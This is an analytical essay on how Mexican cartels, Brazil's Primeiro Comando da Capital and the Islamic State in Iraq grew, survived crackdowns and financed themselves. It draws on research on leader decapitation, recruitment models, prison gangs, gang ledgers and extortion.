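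After a PAN mayor took office, the probability of at least one drug-related killing in a given month was about 8 percentage points higher than under another party's mayor. This is a large effect, since only about 6% of the months in the sample had such a killing. Most of the dead were people in the drug trade, according to Dell's 2012 draft. Killings probably rose because the crackdowns weakened the local cartel and rivals moved in to take its territory. Dell also modeled traffickers as choosing the easiest route to the border, and predicted where they would go when a PAN victory made a route harder to use. Drug seizures rose along the predicted detours, and violence rose there somewhat too.

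The method is convincing for the towns it covers but provides less evidence about towns where one party always wins. Having a PAN mayor is also not the same as having an army battalion. The study therefore supports the claim that crackdowns set off turf wars, but it does not show how many of Mexico's murders the deployment caused.

### Removing the leaders

The government also went after cartel leaders. In 2009 it published a list of 37 wanted traffickers, and by the end of 2012 it had captured or killed 25 of them. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) compared changes in homicides in municipalities where the state had removed a leader or a lieutenant with changes elsewhere. It also used synthetic controls, which are weighted averages of other municipalities whose homicides had followed the same path before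 the removal.

Removing a leader increased killings among traffickers, mostly in the first six months. It also increased homicides in the general population, and that effect lasted longer. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase violence only in municipalities on the drug transport network. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* gives the researchers' four explanations: would-be successors fight each other, rivals attack the weakened cartel, its lower-ranking members start preying on local people, and the cartel may retaliate against the government. Preying on local people would explain why the effect on the general population lasted longer.

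FORRT's *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* reports that a team reran the original data and code and reproduced 13 of the 15 claims it checked. The two failures were small: a mismatch in sample size and p-values that fell exactly on the threshold. Rerunning the code doesn't settle whether the captures caused the violence, though. The government may find it easier to catch a leader whose cartel is already falling apart, in which case some of the killing would have happened anyway.

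Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015) reached a similar result with different data in an independent study, *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*. They estimated that capturing a leader in a municipality increased its homicide rate by about 80% for at least a year. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they add that the extra victims were mainly working-age men and that domestic violence did not change, which suggests that the drug trade was the source. They also found that the first major military operations did not themselves increase homicides.

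Other researchers are less certain about the timing. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence* argues that removing a leader should weaken a criminal group and reduce violence for a while, before the group fragments and new ones appear. The Mexico Violence Resource Project concludes that killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them, but that nobody yet fully understands why removing leaders has the effects it does.

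The policy can also be judged by whether it reduced the threat from particular cartels, as well as by homicides. The blog Borderland Beat (2012) defended it by arguing that the Zetas had become dangerous in so many kinds of crime that the state needed to break them up. The navy killed the Zetas' leader, Heriberto Lazcano, in 2012 and captured his successor in 2013, and the group split into factions that never regained its reach. Decapitation probably did reduce the threat from that one organization, but it harmed people in the places where the factions fought.

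### Splinter groups, extortion and stolen fuel

The Beltrán Leyva brothers broke with the Sinaloa Cartel in 2008 after the army arrested one of them, and their own organization later split into several gangs. By 2020, researchers using newspapers and blogs could identify 150 active groups, most of them small and local.

Small splinter groups usually had no supplier in Colombia and no route across the border, so they moved into businesses that needed only gunmen and control of a locality. They demanded payments from farmers and bus companies, kidnapped people and stole fuel from pipelines. Mexico's state oil company has estimated that fuel theft by cartels costs it $1.6 billion a year. Larger groups made similar moves. In Michoacán, the Knights Templar, which emerged in 2011, charged lime and avocado growers for each harvest and took a share of the iron ore going through the port of Lázaro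 Cárdenas.

These businesses shifted the harm to local people. Exporting cocaine to the United States requires little from most Mexicans except that they ignore it, while extortion takes money directly from residents. Extortion also depends on the local police, who can stop it or join in.

### How many people work for the cartels?

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that the cartels had 175,000 members in 2022, including about 31,000 in the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and nearly 16,000 in the Sinaloa Cartel. About 285,000 people worked for a cartel at some point in the decade to 2022, and by the end of that decade 18% of them were dead and 20% were in prison.

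By the paper's own figures, the cartels lost about 235 members a week to killings and arrests in 2021. They recruited roughly 350 to 370 people a week that year and were still growing. These figures do not support the paper's best-known claim, that the cartels must recruit that many people a week to avoid collapse.

The researchers then projected their estimates to 2027 under different policies.

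| Scenario | Cartel members, change from 2022 | Weekly deaths, change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | +26% | +40% |
| Arrests double | +6% | +8% |
| Recruitment falls by half | −11% | −25% |

Arrests do less because the model fixes their number while recruitment grows with the cartel. With a single cartel and no rivals, the model's growth equation becomes

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \rho C - \eta - \omega C^2$$

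where $\rho$ is the recruitment rate, $\eta$ the number of arrests and $\omega$ the rate of dropouts and splits. Growth is fastest when $C = \rho/2\omega$. The cartel shrinks at every size only if arrests exceed recruitment net of dropouts even at that point, which requires

$$\eta > \frac{\rho^2}{4\omega}$$

Because recruitment is squared, a cartel that recruits 10% faster takes 21% more arrests to dismantle.

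The paper concludes that reducing recruitment is "the only way" to lower violence, which is too strong even if the model is right. In the model, doubling arrests would leave the cartels with about 16% fewer members and prevent nearly a quarter of the deaths, compared with letting trends continue. It looks useless when the comparison is with the 2022 figures instead. The mathematician Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, also points out that a government could reduce recruitment and increase arrests at the same time. Nor does the paper show how a government could halve recruitment. It recommends education and jobs for young men but does not estimate what they would cost or how many recruits they would prevent.

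Rojas's more serious objection is that deaths and arrests don't establish the cartels' total membership. They show roughly how many people the cartels have to replace, but a cartel of 100,000 that recruits 1% of its size and one of 50,000 that recruits 2% both gain 1,000 people. The estimate therefore depends on the researchers' guesses about how many of the dead and imprisoned were members. The researchers varied the resulting totals by only about a fifth, which is a small range given that nobody knows the real numbers.

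Outside experts made other criticisms in the Los Angeles Times' *How many people work for the Mexican drug cartels* (2023). The historian Benjamin Smith noted that the model leaves out police, soldiers and politicians on cartel payrolls. Three US researchers argued that cartels could raise wages if recruits became scarce, which the model's fixed recruitment rate does not allow for. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had counted almost 45,000 people in the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels, close to the model's 47,000. But the DEA included brokers and associates in more than 100 countries, so the match may be a coincidence. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then Mexico's president, rejected both estimates, and Mexico News Daily noted that he gave no conclusive evidence against the model's figure.

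The total could easily be wrong by half. The model is more useful for its simpler point that arrests alone will not shrink an organization that can easily replace the people it loses.

### Mayors, governors and a security minister

The cartels have never tried to take over the national government. Democracy Paradox's *Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley on the Political Logic of Criminal Wars* (2021) explains that they want to control towns and municipalities along trafficking routes. Town governments command local police, keep property records and award contracts, all of which are useful for extortion.

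Michoacán has had this problem for the whole period. In 2009 federal forces arrested about ten of its mayors and more than 20 other officials on suspicion of protecting a cartel, but the cases failed and the courts freed the officials. By 2013 the Knights Templar were so entrenched that farmers formed militias to drive them out. The federal government sent troops and a special commissioner, who took over much of the state government's work. The Templars broke up, but other groups replaced them. In late 2025 gunmen killed a lime growers' leader who had denounced extortion, and then Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, who had demanded tougher action against the cartels.

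Murder is also a way to influence elections. Before the 2024 elections, more than 30 candidates and would-be candidates were murdered, most of them seeking local office. Trejo and Ley studied earlier attacks on officials and candidates, from 2006 to 2012. Chicago Policy Review's *Drug Cartels, Politics, and Violence in Mexico* reports that such attacks were 4.3 to 4.8 times more likely where both local and state authorities opposed the president's party. Trejo and Ley think the federal government gave these places less protection so that voters would blame opposition governors for the violence. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove what federal officials intended.

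In Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa, a cartel publicly forced the national government to back down, though only temporarily. On 17 October 2019 soldiers detained Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the imprisoned Sinaloa leader Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Hundreds of gunmen blocked the roads, burned vehicles and threatened soldiers' families, and the government released him within hours. López Obrador later said he had ordered the release to prevent a massacre. The army captured Ovidio Guzmán again in January 2023, in fighting that killed 29 people, and Mexico extradited him that September.

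The Sinaloa Cartel gained more from bribery than from that battle. Genaro García Luna ran Mexico's federal investigative agency from 2001 to 2005 and then, as security minister until 2012, commanded the federal police in the war on the cartels. A New York jury convicted him in February 2023 of taking millions of dollars from the cartel, and a judge sentenced him to 460 months in prison in October 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Sentenced*, his police escorted the cartel's shipments, unloaded cocaine at Mexico City's airport and lent traffickers uniforms. He also gave the cartel information that it used to avoid arrest and attack its rivals.

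Much of the evidence came from former traffickers hoping for shorter sentences, and the defense stressed that prosecutors had no recording of a bribe. The jury believed the traffickers anyway. Its verdict means that the man in charge of the campaign of 2006 to 2012 was helping the Sinaloa Cartel, so some of the captures may have served the cartel's war against its competitors. This complicates the research on crackdowns, which treats the state as an outside force that disrupts the cartels.

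### Claims about territory

US officials have estimated that cartels control large parts of Mexico. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that a classified CIA study from 2018 had put the share at about 20%. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then the head of US Northern Command, put it at 30% to 35%.

Neither figure came with a published method, and they may not measure the same thing. VanHerck was talking about ungoverned spaces where criminal groups operate, and a group can operate in a place without controlling it. Maps that color a whole state because a cartel has a cell there exaggerate cartel control even more. A percentage of land area also gives more weight to an empty mountain range than to a crowded suburb where every shop pays extortion.

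Some cartels use mines, trenches and armed drones to try to keep the state's forces out of parts of the countryside, but the army can usually get in if it sends enough soldiers. In Culiacán, a city of about a million people with an army base, the cartel's power did not depend on keeping anyone out. In most places considered cartel territory, the cartel and the local authorities are both present, and residents have to obey both.

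### El Mencho's death and the fall in homicides

In February 2025 the United States designated six Mexican criminal groups, including the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels, as foreign terrorist organizations. The designation makes it a crime under US law to knowingly give them money, weapons or other support. It does not authorize military force, although US officials have suggested strikes in Mexico.

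The Sinaloa Cartel was already fighting internally. In July 2024, US agents had arrested one of its founders, Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, after one of El Chapo's sons delivered him to them. Fighting between Zambada's followers and El Chapo's sons began that September and has killed more than a thousand people, which is broadly consistent with the research on removing leaders.

The Jalisco cartel has so far behaved differently. InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026) traces the cartel's origin to arrests, killings and splits in an older group, the Milenio Cartel. The Jalisco cartel's leader, Nemesio "El Mencho" Oseguera, died in a military operation on 22 February 2026. Soldiers reportedly found records showing that some members earned as little as $140 a week. In Small Wars Journal's *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico* (2026), Prieto-Curiel says that even entry-level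 cartel jobs pay at least 50% more than the minimum wage.

In July the US government named El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the cartel's new leader. Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026), in *US Names El Mencho's Successor*, doubted that the cartel had settled the succession, but by August Sánchez (2026), in *A seis meses de la muerte de “El Mencho”*, wrote that he had absolute power. Mexico's navy has arrested Audias Flores Silva, one of two men the US placed just below Valencia González, according to Cuarto Poder's *Después de Nemesio, cómo quedó estructura de grupo criminal*. In October InSight Crime still expected the cartel to keep expanding.

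Official homicide figures fell by half, from 86.9 a day in September 2024 to 43.4 in October 2026, but have not changed since August, according to Crítica's *Homicidos dolosos se redujeron 50 por ciento* (2026). Every state had a lower daily average in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, including Jalisco, despite El Mencho's death. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government has made 74,033 arrests for various crimes since she took office in October 2024.

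These figures are evidence against the recruitment model, which projected more deaths by 2027 even if arrests doubled. They don't refute it, because its projections include missing people and the homicide statistics don't. More than 100,000 Mexicans are on the register of the disappeared, and killers can lower the official count by hiding more bodies. Killings can also fall because one group has won. But hidden bodies alone are unlikely to explain a drop this large in every state, which suggests that the effect of arrests on violence varies more than the model or the studies of leadership decapitation imply.

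In April 2026 US prosecutors charged the governor of Sinaloa, Rubén Rocha Moya, and nine other current and former officials with drug trafficking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Governor Of Sinaloa And Nine Other Current And Former Mexican Officials Charged* alleges that El Chapo's sons helped Rocha win the 2021 election by kidnapping and intimidating his rivals. It also alleges that they paid the state's deputy attorney general about $11,000 a month for protection and warnings of police operations. If this is true, the cartel helped choose a state's government as well as bribing its officials.

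Rocha denies the accusations. He stepped aside in May, returned to office in August and left again a day later, according to CBS News' *Mexican governor accused by U.S. of drug trafficking abruptly resigns*. Sheinbaum, his close ally, has refused to arrest the accused officials, according to ProPublica's *Un punto muerto entre EE.UU. y México*. In December, Derek Maltz, a former head of the DEA, was still calling on Mexico to detain Rocha and hand him over, according to Hernández's *Ex director de la DEA pide a México detener a Rocha Moya* (2026).

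## Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital, from prison gang to transnational power

Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC, "First Command of the Capital") has often gained members from arrests, because it started in a São Paulo state prison and its leaders have run it from prison ever since. In the model that projected the growth of Mexico's cartels, by contrast, every arrest removes a member from a cartel.

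In October 1992, military police put down a riot at Carandiru, a giant prison in São Paulo, and killed 111 inmates, most of them defenseless. The state moved some of the survivors to a harsh maximum-security prison in Taubaté, run by Carandiru's former warden, where they founded the PCC in August 1993. *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) quotes the gang's first statute, which called on inmates to stay united to prevent another massacre. The statute also declared an alliance with Comando Vermelho (CV, "Red Command"), an older gang from Rio de Janeiro. CV's founders were ordinary criminals who had learned to organize from left-wing prisoners whom the military dictatorship held alongside them. The Islamic State later drew recruits from prisons in a similar way.

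The PCC killed its rivals in São Paulo's prisons and offered everyone else a safer life. It banned theft, rape, crack and unauthorized violence among inmates, gave the poorest of them food, medicine and soap, and kept other drugs and cell phones coming in. It also bargained with the authorities over conditions, especially family visits. The state provided little of this protection or aid in its overcrowded prisons.

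### Power over criminals outside

In the late 1990s São Paulo's government tried to break up the PCC by moving its leaders to other prisons, some of them in other states. Each transfer put an experienced organizer among inmates who shared the gang's grievances. The policy helped the PCC take over São Paulo's prison system and set up branches across Brazil.

Control of the prisons then gave the PCC power over criminals who were still free, since many of them expected to go to prison eventually. Biderman, De Mello and colleagues (2018), in *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, describe this as a kind of insurance. A burglar pays a monthly fee while he is free, stops paying if the police arrest him, and gets the gang's protection inside. If his chance of going to prison in a given year is $p$, and he would pay $h$ to avoid the harm he expects there without protection, he should be willing to pay up to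 $p \times h$ a year. A crackdown raises $p$ and overcrowding raises $h$, so both make the protection more valuable. They also make the gang more frightening, because a dealer who cheats it may soon share a cell block with its members.

By 2016 São Paulo state held more than 237,000 prisoners, or 530 for every 100,000 residents. Adorno and Dias (2016), in *Cronologia dos “Ataques de 2006” e a nova configuração de poder*, describe a vicious circle in which the gang and the policy of mass imprisonment strengthened each other. The prisons also protected the PCC from competitors, who could attack a drug corner far more easily than a guarded prison.

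### The revolts of 2001 and 2006

State officials publicly denied for years that the PCC existed. That became impossible on 18 February 2001, when inmates in 29 prisons revolted at the same time during Sunday visits, with thousands of relatives inside. A leader known as Sombra coordinated the revolt by cell phone, and 16 prisoners died. The state responded with a regime of near-total isolation for gang leaders, similar to Italy's 41-bis, and Congress wrote it into federal law in 2003.

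Other members beat Sombra to death five months after the revolt, and in 2002 Marcos Camacho, known as Marcola, pushed out the remaining founders. He testified that under them the gang had murdered 80 or 90 inmates a year, and that he had divided up their power until no real leader was left. Marcola had an obvious reason to deny in court that he led the gang, but one of the deposed founders agreed that the system had changed. In his time, he said, the founders gave orders without consulting anyone, and everyone else obeyed.

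In May 2006 the state government decided to move PCC leaders to a maximum-security prison. From 12 May gunmen attacked police stations, officers' homes, banks and buses, while inmates revolted in more than 90 prisons, by Lessing and Denyer Willis's count. The state counted 293 attacks by 18 May, including 82 on buses and 56 on police officers' homes, according to the legal news site Migalhas. São Paulo, Brazil's largest city, came to a standstill for four days. The attacks stopped after officials met Marcola face to face, though the state government denied making a deal.

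Lessing and Denyer Willis think the relative calm that followed points to unspoken agreements between the authorities and the gang. In his earlier research on the city's police, Denyer Willis described a shared understanding of who could be killed, where and why. It collapsed in 2012, when police and the PCC began killing each other again. The calm alone is weak evidence of an agreement, since the PCC might have just wanted to avoid another police response like the one in 2006.

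### Who killed whom in May 2006

Research on police and forensic reports counted 564 people shot dead in the state between 12 and 21 May. According to a report published by the Brazilian government, 59 were public agents and 505 were civilians. Some popular accounts wrongly blame the PCC for all 564 deaths. Adorno and Dias give a lower total of 439 for a period one day shorter.

The gang killed first. University researchers counted 33 officers killed in the first two nights, Time reported. Police then killed many people they described as suspects, including 38 between one Monday night and the next morning, according to Human Rights Watch (2006). By 18 May the state had acknowledged 107 civilian deaths in clashes with the police. Researchers later found signs of police execution in 122 killings, according to Harvard Law School's *Report documents role of state violence and corruption in organized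 crime*. Nobody has established who killed most of the other victims. Relatives and human rights groups blame police death squads, but some may have died in ordinary murders, because the research seems to have counted every fatal shooting.

The uneven investigations are one reason so much remains unknown. Detectives at least partly solved 12 of 14 cases of attacks on officials but properly investigated only 4 of 31 suspected death-squad attacks on civilians, according to Conectas' *What is stopping the Crimes of May from being solved*. In August 2026 a federal high court ruled that a five-year time limit did not apply to a lawsuit seeking reparations, and told São Paulo's courts to consider the claims (Conectas, *Understand the decision by the STJ that recognizes the May Crimes*, 2026). The killings were also useful propaganda for the PCC, which had always told inmates that they needed protection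 from the police.

### Dues, courts and ledgers

In 2012 police arrested a PCC bookkeeper and a disciplinarian, and an official later gave Denyer Willis more than 500 of the seized files. The files cover about a year of the gang's business in the interior of São Paulo state, outside the capital and its port. Lessing and Denyer Willis used them to work out how the PCC controlled hundreds of dealers it rarely saw.

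Committees run each level of the organization. A central committee, most of whose members are in the same prison, makes the final decisions. Below it, members rotate through unpaid posts such as bookkeeper and messenger. They pay monthly dues and must buy raffle tickets. The organization keeps separate accounts for the drug business.

In the five months with financial records, the interior branch supplied 550 kilograms of crack and 90 of powder cocaine on credit to about 500 dealers in 89 towns. Crack brought in 92% of the revenue, although the gang forbids inmates to use it. The branch bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilogram and charged dealers 8,500, so it would break even if 23.5% of the debt went unpaid. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that 14% to 27% did. The branch spent $500 on Easter eggs for children and much of its margin, about $45,000 a month, on vans and buses that took prisoners'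 families to distant prisons on visiting days.

The gang seldom used violence against dealers who didn't pay. It suspended a member for 15 days the first time, suspended him for longer the second time and expelled him the third. Only one of the 203 punishments in the files was an execution. The clerks recorded each punishment with its date, place and reason, and members elsewhere could look it up. An imprisoned leader told Lessing that new arrivals report their own past punishments, because the gang can check and treats lying as a serious offense. Even a short suspension could therefore damage a criminal's reputation wherever he went.

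More serious cases go to the gang's juries of imprisoned leaders, who hear witnesses, often by phone. The juries can sentence a member to death for killing without permission. Residents who are not involved in crime also bring disputes to the juries.

Lessing and Denyer Willis conclude that members obey largely because they see the rules as fair. The files only partly support this, because they cover one region for about a year and the disciplinarian may have left out some violent punishments, though Lessing and Denyer Willis think this unlikely. Other researchers put more weight on fear. Mild punishments are compatible with either view, since a gang that can reach a man in any prison in the state doesn't need to hurt him often.

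### Did the PCC reduce São Paulo's murders?

The city of São Paulo had almost 50 homicides per 100,000 people in 1999 and about 10 in 2013. Many researchers attribute part of the decline to the PCC's ban on unauthorized killing.

Biderman and colleagues tested the idea in 510 favelas, poor informal settlements that the gang entered at different times between 2005 and 2009. They dated its arrival from when callers to an anonymous crime hotline began to mention it. After it arrived, a favela had about 0.1 fewer reported violent crimes a month, a fall of 11% from the 2005 average, and no clear change in property crime. Homicides also appeared to fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The arrival dates are doubtful too, because the share of these favelas with a mention of the PCC jumped from 46% to 74% in about two months after the attacks of May 2006, and some callers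 were probably reacting to the news.

Studies of larger areas find little sign that the gang lowered homicides. In a working paper, Justus, Kahn and Cerqueira noted that homicides fell in about 500 of the state's 645 municipalities. The published version (Justus, Cerqueira and Kahn, 2018) found no support at the state level for the view that the PCC caused the fall. Freire (2018), in *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil*, used a synthetic control to estimate that state policies saved about 20,000 lives. Igarapé Institute's *Violent crime in São Paulo has dropped dramatically* also attributes most of the drop to better policing and gun control.

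Pantaleão (2025), in *Peace Dividends*, defends the view that the PCC helped reduce homicides. He objects that Justus and colleagues measured the gang's strength by its attacks in 2006, which show where its leaders chose to attack rather than where the gang was strongest. He adds that Freire dated the gang's consolidation too late, since it spread through the favelas mostly between 2003 and 2006. These are good objections, but Pantaleão also credits Biderman and colleagues with showing a fall in homicides, when their firm result was for violent crime as a whole.

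The PCC probably reduced violence where it ruled. But an effect of about 11% is far too small to explain the 80% fall in the city's murder rate, which began before the gang controlled most favelas. Pantaleão found that jobs, registered firms and night-time lighting all increased after the gang arrived. Unlike many Mexican groups, the PCC does not systematically extort residents or shops, so residents and shopkeepers had less reason to want it gone.

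### Paraguay, Santos and the break with Comando Vermelho

Street sales were a modest business. The interior branch took in about 3.9 million reais in the five months on record, or roughly 10 million a year. São Paulo authorities estimate that the whole gang has taken in at least 4.9 billion reais ($876 million) a year since 2020. Inflation and the capital's larger market explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from exports.

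The PCC turned to exporting cocaine around 2014. It buys in Bolivia, Peru and Colombia, moves much of the drug through Paraguay, and ships it to Europe and West Africa from Santos, South America's largest port, near São Paulo. In Europe it works with the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy. The June 2016 killing of Jorge Rafaat, who dominated trafficking in the Paraguayan border town of Pedro Juan Caballero, opened the border to the gang. Gunmen linked to the PCC killed him by firing a heavy machine gun into his armored car.

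By then the PCC was recruiting in every Brazilian state, which brought it into conflict with local gangs allied to CV. The PCC and CV ended their long truce in 2016. On 1 January 2017 a CV ally, Família do Norte, killed dozens of inmates in a prison in Manaus, many of them PCC members. The PCC retaliated within two weeks with massacres in prisons in Boa Vista and near Natal. More than 100 people died in the three prisons. The violence spread to the streets of northern cities, where, unlike in São Paulo, neither side was strong enough to forbid killing.

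The gang kept growing anyway. It had about 29,000 initiated members in 2018. More recent reports, cited in the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *The PCC's mafia moment*, put the number at over 40,000, in 28 countries.

### Fuel, investment funds and the US designation

In August 2025, 1,400 officers in ten states raided businesses along Brazil's fuel supply chain, from importers to filling stations, in an operation called Carbono Oculto ("Hidden Carbon"). Investigators said the PCC had put its earnings from fuel into at least 40 investment funds, which were run by prominent financial institutions and held 30 billion reais ($5.6 billion) in assets. The gang probably didn't own all of this money, which was about six times its estimated yearly revenue. Either the funds also held other people's money or the fuel business was earning far more than anyone had realized.

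A few weeks later, on 15 September, three men with rifles killed Ruy Ferraz Fontes, São Paulo's former police chief, on a busy road near Santos. He had led the first police task force against the PCC in the 1990s and had moved its senior leaders to federal prisons in 2019. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime thinks the gang was very likely responsible and may have wanted to scare officials away from its finances. But the PCC had been threatening Fontes since at least 2010, and he had lost his police escort when he retired, so the motive may only have been revenge.

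The United States designated the PCC and CV as foreign terrorist organizations in 2026, as it had six Mexican groups the year before. The designation took effect on 5 June and revived a dispute over Brazil's sovereignty (Fonseca, *US Terror Designation of Brazil's Two Biggest Gangs Takes Effect*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed it without the Brazilian government's agreement (Jornal do Commercio, *EUA oficializam classificação de CV e PCC como organizações terroristas*, 2026). Brazil's foreign ministry told Congress that the designation could lead to US military action on Brazilian soil, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil (*Itamaraty*, 2026). The US ban on supporting the PCC is probably a more immediate danger to the gang than military action, because it keeps money in investment funds and few banks would risk losing access to dollars to keep a client.

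### A threat to the state, or a business beside it?

Lessing and Denyer Willis call the PCC Brazil's foremost threat to state authority, a description that fits the prisons best. In 2019 the gang controlled more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state alone, where its members set the rules of daily life even though guards hold the keys. The gang also has influence in the favelas, but it does not keep the police out.

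The PCC can coerce the government, but it has won few identifiable concessions by doing so. Its attacks in 2006 brought officials to Marcola's prison, but the state still moved him to a federal prison in 2019, and no comparable wave of attacks followed. The PCC may have had too much to lose by then. A police crackdown on the port of Santos would have hurt it far more in 2019, when it was exporting cocaine, than in 2001, when it was still a prison gang.

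For most of the past decade, the PCC has mainly profited while coexisting with the state, and has had good reason not to bring it down. The Fontes murder could mean this is changing, but one killing is not enough to tell. Police violence could also provoke a new conflict. Police killings in São Paulo rose by 61% in 2024, to more than 800, and two large operations around Santos in 2023 and 2024 left at least 92 people dead without weakening the gang's control of the area. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime recommends going after the gang's money instead. That seems right, because the PCC has survived thirty years of arrests, and its investments in fuel and finance give people with no criminal record a stake in protecting it.

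## The Islamic State's recovery from near-defeat in 2010 to a caliphate in 2014

Like the PCC, the Islamic State recruited many of its members in prison, but it wanted to replace governments rather than do business beside them. It began as one of many Sunni groups that took up arms after the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The invasion ended decades of rule by Sunni Arabs, a minority in Iraq, and gave the Shia majority control of the government. The group's Jordanian founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, pledged loyalty to Osama bin Laden in 2004 and renamed the group al-Qaeda in Iraq. He bombed Shia civilians as well as US troops, hoping to start a sectarian war in which Sunnis would need his protection. A US airstrike killed him in June 2006. That October his successors declared an Islamic State of Iraq, although they governed very little of the country.

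### The tribal revolt and the retreat to Mosul

*Al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI)* (Gold and Faber, 2017) puts the group's peak strength in these years at 5,000 to 10,000 members. By the summer of 2006, the group was the most powerful organization in Anbar, the mostly Sunni desert province west of Baghdad. It murdered tribal leaders who resisted it. *Foundations of the Islamic State* (Johnston, Shapiro and colleagues, 2016) counts four attempts by Anbar's tribes to side with the Americans between 2004 and early 2006. All four failed, mainly because of the group's violent retaliation.

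Another attempt began in September 2006, when 17 sheikhs formed an alliance known as the Awakening. Their leader, Sattar Abu Risha, was a minor sheikh who smuggled goods and robbed travelers, and he had first turned against the group because it was taking over his business. This time US troops protected the tribes that rebelled. In early 2007 Washington sent more soldiers to Iraq, a deployment known as the surge, and US commanders extended the Anbar model to other provinces. By the end of the year more than 91,000 Iraqis, most of them Sunnis, had joined the program. Unlike foreign soldiers, they could recognize the group's members. In its own bulletins, the group claimed 65 attacks in Anbar in the first half of August 2007 and one in all of September.

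The survivors moved north to Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, where raids weakened them. Fewer than 22% of the people on the group's Mosul payroll in 2007 were still on it in January 2009, and new recruits did not make up for the losses. In the spring of 2010, US and Iraqi forces killed or captured 34 of the group's 42 top leaders. The two most senior died, and Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi took over in May.

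### How many members survived

Leon Panetta, then CIA director, told Congress in June 2011 that the group had about 1,000 members left. Iraqi intelligence officials put the number at roughly 700 at the end of that year. *Harbingers of the Caliphate* (Baker 2016) cites both figures, which may be compatible because they are rough and six months apart. Another intelligence estimate held that the group had lost 95% of its strength by the time US forces left in December 2011. A fall from a peak of 5,000–10,000 members to 700 would be a loss of 86% to 93%, so the 95% estimate is either slightly too high or based on a larger peak.

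These estimates probably leave out the members in prison, many of whom later rejoined. They are also a poor guide to how much harm the survivors could do. Lewis (2013), in *Al-Qaeda in Iraq Resurgent*, reports that violence of all kinds killed 300 to 400 people a month in Iraq from September 2010 to December 2011. She judges that the group could still carry out attacks at that point but did not threaten the state's survival. It had returned to the nuisance stage, although in most countries that many deaths would be a national emergency.

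### Extortion in Mosul

The group survived in Mosul partly because it could still make money there. In February 2009, US-led forces captured one of its administrators, along with ledgers of income and spending from late August 2008 to the end of January 2009. Johnston and colleagues found that the group had taken in $4.82 million over that period, almost $1 million a month, while it was losing members quickly.

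| Source of income | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel, including filling stations, trucking and resale of hijacked loads | $1.87 million | 38.7% |
| Extortion from contractors and companies | $1.83 million | 37.9% |
| Spoils, meaning property taken by force | $0.95 million | 19.7% |
| Real estate | $0.13 million | 2.8% |
| Other | $0.04 million | 0.9% |

Firms with reconstruction contracts typically paid the group 10% to 20% of a contract's value. A mobile-phone company seems to have paid it $200,000 a month to operate in northern Iraq. The group also reportedly stole 26 ledgers of property deeds and resold some of the properties. Captured letters describe a small-scale form of state capture, in which two of its operatives gained positions in local government and reconstruction bodies that let them steer contracts.

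In Anbar in 2005 and 2006, about half of the group's income came from selling stolen goods such as generators and construction equipment. In Mosul it depended more on regular payments from businesses, which can continue for as long as the businesses do. The records show no meaningful funding from foreign governments or private donors, and this was deliberate. One of the group's strategists thought that foreign patrons ruined the movements they paid for, and quoted the proverb "Make your dog hungry and he will follow you."

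The group spent nearly everything it raised. Its largest expense was pay and rent for members, at 38.5% of spending, while weapons and military operations took about 15%. Another 5% went to a committee for detainees, which may have supported prisoners' families or paid for lawyers and bribes. Courts received 2.2%, very little for an organization that called itself a state.

The accounts cover only five months and one region, so they cannot show what the whole organization earned. A single haul of spoils in January 2009 supplied about 14% of the income they record, and income from contractors fell by 62% between September 2008 and January 2009, after US forces killed Abu Qaswarah, the group's commander in northern Iraq and one of its best fundraisers. But a letter captured in April 2010 lists much the same sources of income, and the press was still reporting extortion in Mosul in 2011. The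 group therefore probably had a steady income even when it was down to several hundred members.

### Murders of Sunni opponents and recruitment in prison

The group used its remaining strength largely against the Sunnis who had helped to defeat it. One of its slogans called for nine bullets for traitors and one for the enemy. In July 2010 a suicide bomber killed more than 40 Awakening fighters as they lined up for their pay near Baghdad. In March 2012 gunmen dressed as police entered the Anbar town of Haditha and killed two police commanders and 25 other members of the security forces. These killings removed people who could identify the group's members and made others less willing to inform on them.

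Prisons helped the Islamic State replace the members it had lost. US and Iraqi forces had detained tens of thousands of men, often on thin evidence, and held committed jihadists alongside men who had no firm loyalty to any group. Baghdadi had spent most of 2004 in US custody. The group could recruit among the prisoners, but unlike the PCC, it needed its members outside prison.

### The "Breaking the Walls" campaign

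On 21 July 2012 Baghdadi announced a campaign called "Breaking the Walls", whose aims included freeing prisoners. Over the next year the group attacked prisons eight times and carried out 24 waves of car bombings. Lewis defines a wave as a day with six or more car bombs. The first wave, two days after the announcement, involved 30 bombs in cities across Iraq. An attack on that scale required workshops, drivers and someone to coordinate them, so the group must have begun rebuilding well before the announcement.

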